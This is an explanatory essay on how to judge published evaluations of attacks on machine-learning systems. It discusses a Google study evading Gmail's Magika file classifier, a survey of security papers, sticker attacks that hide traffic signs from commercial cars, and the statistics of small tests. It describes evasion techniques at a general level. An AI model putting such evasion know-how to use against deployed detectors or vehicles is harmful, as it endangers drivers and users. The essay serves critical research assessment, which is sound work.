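This collaboration also avoided the hardest step for most researchers, which is finding somebody at the company who will help. One co-author's website lists Nasr and nine colleagues on the study, and seven of the ten also wrote the paper that introduced Magika, all as Google employees. The attackers therefore included people who had built the model and worked with Gmail to install it. The study is poor evidence that a university researcher who wrote to Google with the same proposal would get the same access.

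### What outsiders still can't check

The researchers kept their attack code private so that criminals couldn't use it, though universities may ask for access. They published the code for the defence but not the training data, which belongs to Google. An outsider can gather similar files from the same two sources the researchers used, but a model trained on them won't be quite the same as theirs.

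She may also have to write some of the training code. Metitieri and Fratantonio (2024) announced the release of everything, including the training software, in *Magika*, a summary of the project. Yet in July 2026 Google's project page, also titled *Magika*, still listed only the program that runs the model and the code that connects it to other software as open, with more promised soon. If the training software isn't public, the attacker in the study had more help than a real one would.

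Gmail's current model is a bigger obstacle, because nobody outside Google can download it. The study was possible because the public model matched Gmail's, and the repair ended that match. The public model has changed as well. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a version that recognises more than 200 file types and was trained partly on artificial files generated by Google's language model Gemini. At least three models are now called Magika: the one in the study, the current public one, and the one in Gmail. The project page still mentions that Magika routes Gmail's files, which is true but could mislead a researcher into thinking that she is testing Gmail's model.

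Google's Gmail team also approved the results before publication. This is encouraging because the attack worked, but Gmail already had the defence by then. Readers can't tell whether the team asked for anything to be left out, or whether it would have approved the results without a defence in place.

Google could let outsiders check the main claim without revealing the key. An independent group could prepare altered files using its own replicas. Google could then run the files through Gmail's current model and report the type the model assigned to each. The group would have to trust Google to report the results honestly, but it could choose the files and the number of changed bytes, including numbers well above 50.

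## Judging what a published evaluation shows

Most readers of a paper about an attack can't repeat its experiments, especially if they involved Gmail or a new car, so they have to work out from the text what a success rate measures and how far it applies to a system that people use. The 90% in the Gmail study, for example, was how often the attack fooled one model on the researchers' own machines. Many papers have a similar gap between what was tested and the system people use, because researchers can only test what they can get access to.

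### What researchers tested from 2019 to 2021

The survey by Apruzzese and colleagues gives an idea of how often researchers tested real systems. The team started with the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, selected 131 related to machine learning, and kept the 88 that dealt with attacks on models or defences against them. Two people read each paper independently, answered the same 12 questions about it, and compared their answers.

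Of the 88 papers, 63% experimented on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 80% tested only models the researchers trained themselves, on either private data or standard public data sets (benchmarks). The other 20% tested real systems. Just over half (51%) released their code.

The 20% figure uses a broad definition of testing a real system. A paper counted if any part of its evaluation used a model deployed in practice, and the survey included very popular public models such as the object detector YOLO. It also counted a paper whose researchers had a cloud service train a model and then attacked that model. The survey's table of individual papers marks 16 of the 88 (18%) as testing real systems. Nine of these tested closed systems, six tested open ones, and one tested both. None tested an invisible system, such as a working mail filter or intrusion detector.

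The survey gives conflicting figures for the share of papers that built only a model and no other stage of the pipeline. The share is 20% in the main text but nearly 80% in the appendix, which explains how the papers were coded. The appendix figure is more reliable, and the 20% probably refers to papers that built at least one other stage.

These figures are dated, and some were already changing during the survey period: the share of papers using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021, and the share releasing code rose from about 25% to 65%. The share testing real systems showed no clear trend, at six of 23 papers in 2019, two of 24 in 2020 and eight of 41 in 2021. The survey also left out machine-learning conferences, where many attacks first appear, and ended before most of the research on language-model products.

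### Trying published attacks on cars

Traffic signs are a good way to check whether laboratory results carry over, because several groups have published attacks on sign detectors and cars are easy to rent. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of these attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They prepared each attack on two public detectors, then tested the altered signs on four car models, using a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised one each, which made 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

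Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one public model to another.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

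The laboratory figures didn't even predict which attack would do best on commercial cars. FTE had the highest transfer rate, and its designers had reported fooling one commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. The survey of 88 papers had counted the SIB paper as a test of a real system, although SIB's designers had not tried the attack on a commercial car.

Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car. RP2 fooled that car every time, though it had transferred to other public models less than a fifth of the time. So laboratory results can also make a product look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms or still be using an older design, but they couldn't inspect the detector to check.

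*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. The two results are compatible because the earlier attack made the car mistake one sign for another, and Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks of that kind. The earlier result is evidence about one kind of attack on one system in 2019, so a reader can't extend it to other cars without further testing.

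### Cars that remember a sign

The researchers found a feature in the cars that may explain many of the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

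To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the detector at every moment when the car could memorise the sign, but to make the car see a fake sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose there are five such moments and the attack works at each independently with probability 0.5. Hiding the sign then works with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while making a fake sign appear works with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A paper that reported the average over all video frames would give both attacks 50%.

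Wang and colleagues turned this into a measure that other researchers can calculate without a car. They divide the approach to the sign into *n* equal stretches and measure the share of frames, *f*, in which the attack hides the sign in each stretch. The estimated success rate of a hiding attack is

f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, where k = d ÷ (n × v × t)

Here *d* is the distance from which the detector can normally detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The exponent *k* is the number of chances the car has to memorise the sign in each stretch.

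When the attacker knew the detector completely, the success rate under this measure fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. For attacks moved to six other public detectors, the average success rate under this measure fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.7% the researchers had found on the cars. The measure can also change which research looks worthwhile. One published refinement to fake-sign attacks raised the average success rate over frames from under 70% to over 80%, but raised the estimated success rate against a car with a memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

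The memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car on which two attacks succeeded had it, and the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection. The formula also treats each moment as independent. If poor light or a well-placed sticker hides the sign at one moment, it will probably hide it at the next, so the attack will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

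The speed of the test also matters. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, so the car took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. At 25 miles per hour it would have taken less than three. By the researchers' formula, the car had five times as many chances to memorise the sign at the lower speed. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment would hide the sign 73% of the time if there were three such moments, but only 21% of the time if there were 15. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal speed.

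The researchers tested these cars only with attacks that hide signs, so the prediction that fake signs are an easier attack remains untested on them. The prediction is consistent with a case in which a phantom stop sign stopped a Tesla after appearing for a fraction of a second.

### What an average success rate can include

In the earlier simulator study by Wang and colleagues, the best attack (RP2) had a success rate of 71.2%, averaged over nine stretches of road between 4 and 45 metres from the sign. But the detector, an old version of YOLO, never found even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away, and every miss beyond that distance still counted as a success for the attack.

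The study also gives the detection rates for an ordinary sign, so a reader can calculate how often the detector would have missed it anyway:

| Distance from the sign | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 45 metres | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| 4 to 30 metres | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| 4 to 20 metres | 35.3% | 24.4% |
| 4 to 10 metres | 25.9% | 0% |

All four rows come from the same measurements of the same printed sign. Each stretch has equal weight, although the nearest is only one metre long. Over the full distance, the attack raised the detector's miss rate by about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack clearly worked only within 10 metres, which is too close for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour to stop in time. A reader who saw only the 71.2% would think that the attack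 had badly fooled the detector and the rest of the car had compensated, when in this case the attack had caused few extra misses to compensate for.

The study's main result, that the original attacks had no effect on the car's driving, also depends on details of the test. One of the five attacks barely worked on its own detector, succeeding 5.2% of the time, possibly because the researchers used a different version of the detector than the attack's designers had. The result also changed with the car's settings. At 35 miles per hour, with a tracker that dropped a sign after five or six frames without a detection, the original FTE attack made the car run the stop sign in 20% to 50% of trials when braking was gentle and in none when braking was harder.

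Attacks on other objects could also work well in their original form. An adversarial T-shirt, designed to hide its wearer from a detector, led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs before the researchers redesigned it and 82% afterward. So the study is good evidence that an attack can fool a detector without affecting the car, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

### Products that fall to simpler attacks

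A complicated attack may fail against a product that a simple attack would beat. The commercial phishing detector, for example, had trouble with blurred and cropped logos. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe an attack by Zheng and colleagues on commercial speech recognition services. The attackers knew nothing about the services' models and couldn't send them test queries. They relied on their knowledge of speech, guessing that an adversarial recording would transfer better if it kept some features of a natural spoken command.

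The 2020 malware contest is a similar case. The winning attackers got past every detector and remarked that known, simple techniques had been enough, even though the best detector combined machine learning with signatures and other checks. Using several layers therefore doesn't automatically make a detector hard to evade. But the detectors were contest entries and gave attackers an estimate of how likely each file was to be malware, so the contest is only indirect evidence about commercial antivirus products.

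If a paper reports that gradient-based attacks failed against a product, a reader should check whether the researchers also tried easier methods. If they didn't, the paper shows only that one difficult method failed.

### Whether papers assume too much

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, from IBM Research, argues that researchers' assumptions give attackers too much freedom and defenders too little. For example, papers often assume that an attacker can get round any defence that isn't part of the model, so a defence has to be built into the model and almost perfect to count as a success. A rule that closes an account after ten suspicious pictures might stop most attackers, but it would not count in such a test. The IBM researchers think these assumptions have held back work on defences, and that conferences have reinforced them by accepting papers that make them.

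Apruzzese and colleagues think it unfair that reviewers may reject a paper about a defence because it assumes an attacker without perfect knowledge, even if that is the attacker a company is most likely to face.

There is a good case for testing a model alone. During the discussion with Sophos, Biggio argued that people need to know when a model isn't learning what they expect, and such a test can show this. These tests have also led to successful attacks on real systems. The attack on Gmail began with a public model, and RP2, which its designers had tested only on public detectors, later worked on a production car.

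The argument for testing against the worst case is also strong. An anonymous reviewer of the survey thought it reasonable for a defence to assume that an attacker can only send queries, but rejected relying on the attacker's ignorance of what the defender is doing. Secrets can leak, and a test against an attacker who knows everything shows how well the defence would hold up if they did.

Both sides can be right about the same experiment, because much of the dispute is about what to conclude from it. A test of an isolated model can support the claim that someone who knows the model can fool it, or that one design is easier to fool than another, but not that criminals can get past the product. The test isn't really a worst case for the product either, because an attacker who knows the whole system might exploit the code that connects the models, as Evtimov and colleagues found at Microsoft.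 The IBM criticism is most convincing when a paper dismisses a practical defence because an attacker with unlimited queries and no fear of being caught could eventually beat it.

### Results that don't get published

Readers see only the experiments that researchers wrote up and reviewers accepted. In the survey, 72% of the papers were about attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that reviewers usually consider attacks more novel than defences. A team that tries to attack a car with a printed sticker and fails has less to report, and may not know whether the car resisted the attack or the sticker was badly printed.

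Publishing only successful tests can make an attack that doesn't work look effective. Suppose a car misses one ordinary stop sign in 20, and 20 teams each make one drive past a sign with a useless sticker on it. The chance that at least one team sees the car miss its sign is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only that team publishes, readers will see one successful attack and no failures.

The example is invented, but the researchers behind the two earlier tests of sign-hiding or fake-sign attacks on commercial systems confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once. Nothing suggests that these successes were flukes, but readers can't rule it out.

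Some papers do report failed attacks in detail. Apruzzese and colleagues praise one by Barradas and colleagues. Barradas and colleagues first tested attackers who didn't know the detector existed, then gave them more knowledge step by step. The least informed attackers failed, which is useful for a company to know because those are the attackers it is most likely to face.

### What a few attempts can show

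A short calculation shows how much a small test can establish. If an attack has a true success rate *p* and the attempts are independent, it will succeed *n* times out of *n* with probability pⁿ, and fail every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A common standard is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. This gives a one-sided limit with 95% confidence:

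| Number of attempts | If all succeed, the true rate is above | If none succeed, the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

One success in one attempt shows only that the attack works more than 5% of the time. Twenty attempts that all fail are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%, which would be enough for a spammer who sends a million messages. In the simulator study, ten runs without a violation at a given speed are consistent with a violation rate of up to 26%.

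Wang and colleagues wrote that they couldn't calculate the statistical significance of individual combinations in the car tests, because each gave the same result three times and the usual tests need some variation. The calculation above, which doesn't need variation, shows that the two successful combinations work more than 37% of the time, and that any one of the other 28 might still work up to 63% of the time. The failures are much stronger evidence when taken together. If all 28 worked just one time in ten, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be about one in 7,000.

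These figures all assume independent attempts, but three drives past the same sign on the same sunny afternoon are hardly independent. If the printer got a colour slightly wrong, the attack may fail all three times for that one reason. Wang and colleagues inferred from the lack of variation that more attempts would give the same result. They may be right, but then the second and third drives added little information, and the 37% and 63% limits are too tight. In the extreme case, three drives provide no more information than one. Testing a fresh print on another day would be more informative than a fourth drive past the old one.

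The researchers tested each sign only three times because doing this for 14 signs already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a much longer session. A reader can accept this reason and still use the wider limits.

### Questions to ask of a paper

Suppose a newspaper cites a paper and reports that stickers can hide stop signs from a third of new cars. A reader can check the claim against the paper by asking a few questions, and the car tests show how much the answers can matter.

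A reader should first check which stages the researchers tested and what they counted as success. In the car tests, an attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. This covers the camera, the detector and the memory, which is more than most papers cover. It doesn't cover the brakes or the driver, so a success doesn't mean that the car would have run the stop sign. The reader should also check the results with unaltered signs. In these tests, every car recognised them on every drive, so ordinary misses are unlikely to explain the two successes. The signs were put up temporarily on a parking roof and weren't on any map, so stored map data can't have helped the cars resist the other attacks.

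The reader also needs to know which version of the system was tested, and when. The paper gives the cars' model years, 2023 and 2024, but a carmaker can change the software without changing the model year, so the results describe those cars as they were on the day of the test. Online services can change even faster, so a paper about one should give the exact test dates.

An agreement with a company can limit what a paper reveals. Wang and colleagues rented or borrowed the cars they tested, so they didn't need the makers' help. They told all the makers afterwards and agreed with them not to reveal exactly which cars they had tested. The paper names five models, of which they had tested four, and doesn't identify the one that two attacks fooled, so an owner of one of the five can't tell from it whether her car was vulnerable. If a company gave permission or took part, the reader should check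 whether it could veto the results.

A reader should then check how many attempts each percentage is based on. The 6.7% is an average over 90 drives, three for each of 30 combinations, and two of those combinations worked every time. The average is useful to someone choosing an attack to use on an unknown car, but a driver of the vulnerable car would care about the 100% success rate.

The researchers estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. Different models from one brand may use different cameras or software, so "at least" is too strong. The newspaper's "a third of new cars" would also be a misreading, because the 33.2% is the share of systems that the tests might represent, and most of the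 tested cars resisted every attack.

Failures are easy to check in this case because the paper lists all 30 combinations. When a paper reports only successes, it helps to look for signs of how the researchers chose their examples. They may have picked the five pictures that worked best, or stopped testing after the first success. Readers can't work out the success rate from a sentence such as "we show successful examples".

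Finally, a reader should ask whether somebody else could repeat the evaluation. None of the three original groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks from the papers, with advice from the attacks' designers. They compared each rebuilt attack with the original under similar conditions. The rebuilt RP2 reached 60.5%, compared with 63.5% for the original, and FTE reached 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. But SIB reached 84.5%, compared with 60.5%, so the rebuilt version was noticeably different and the original might not have succeeded on the car. Likewise, when FTE failed on all four cars, its designers could reply that their own version might have worked, and nobody else can check this without their code.
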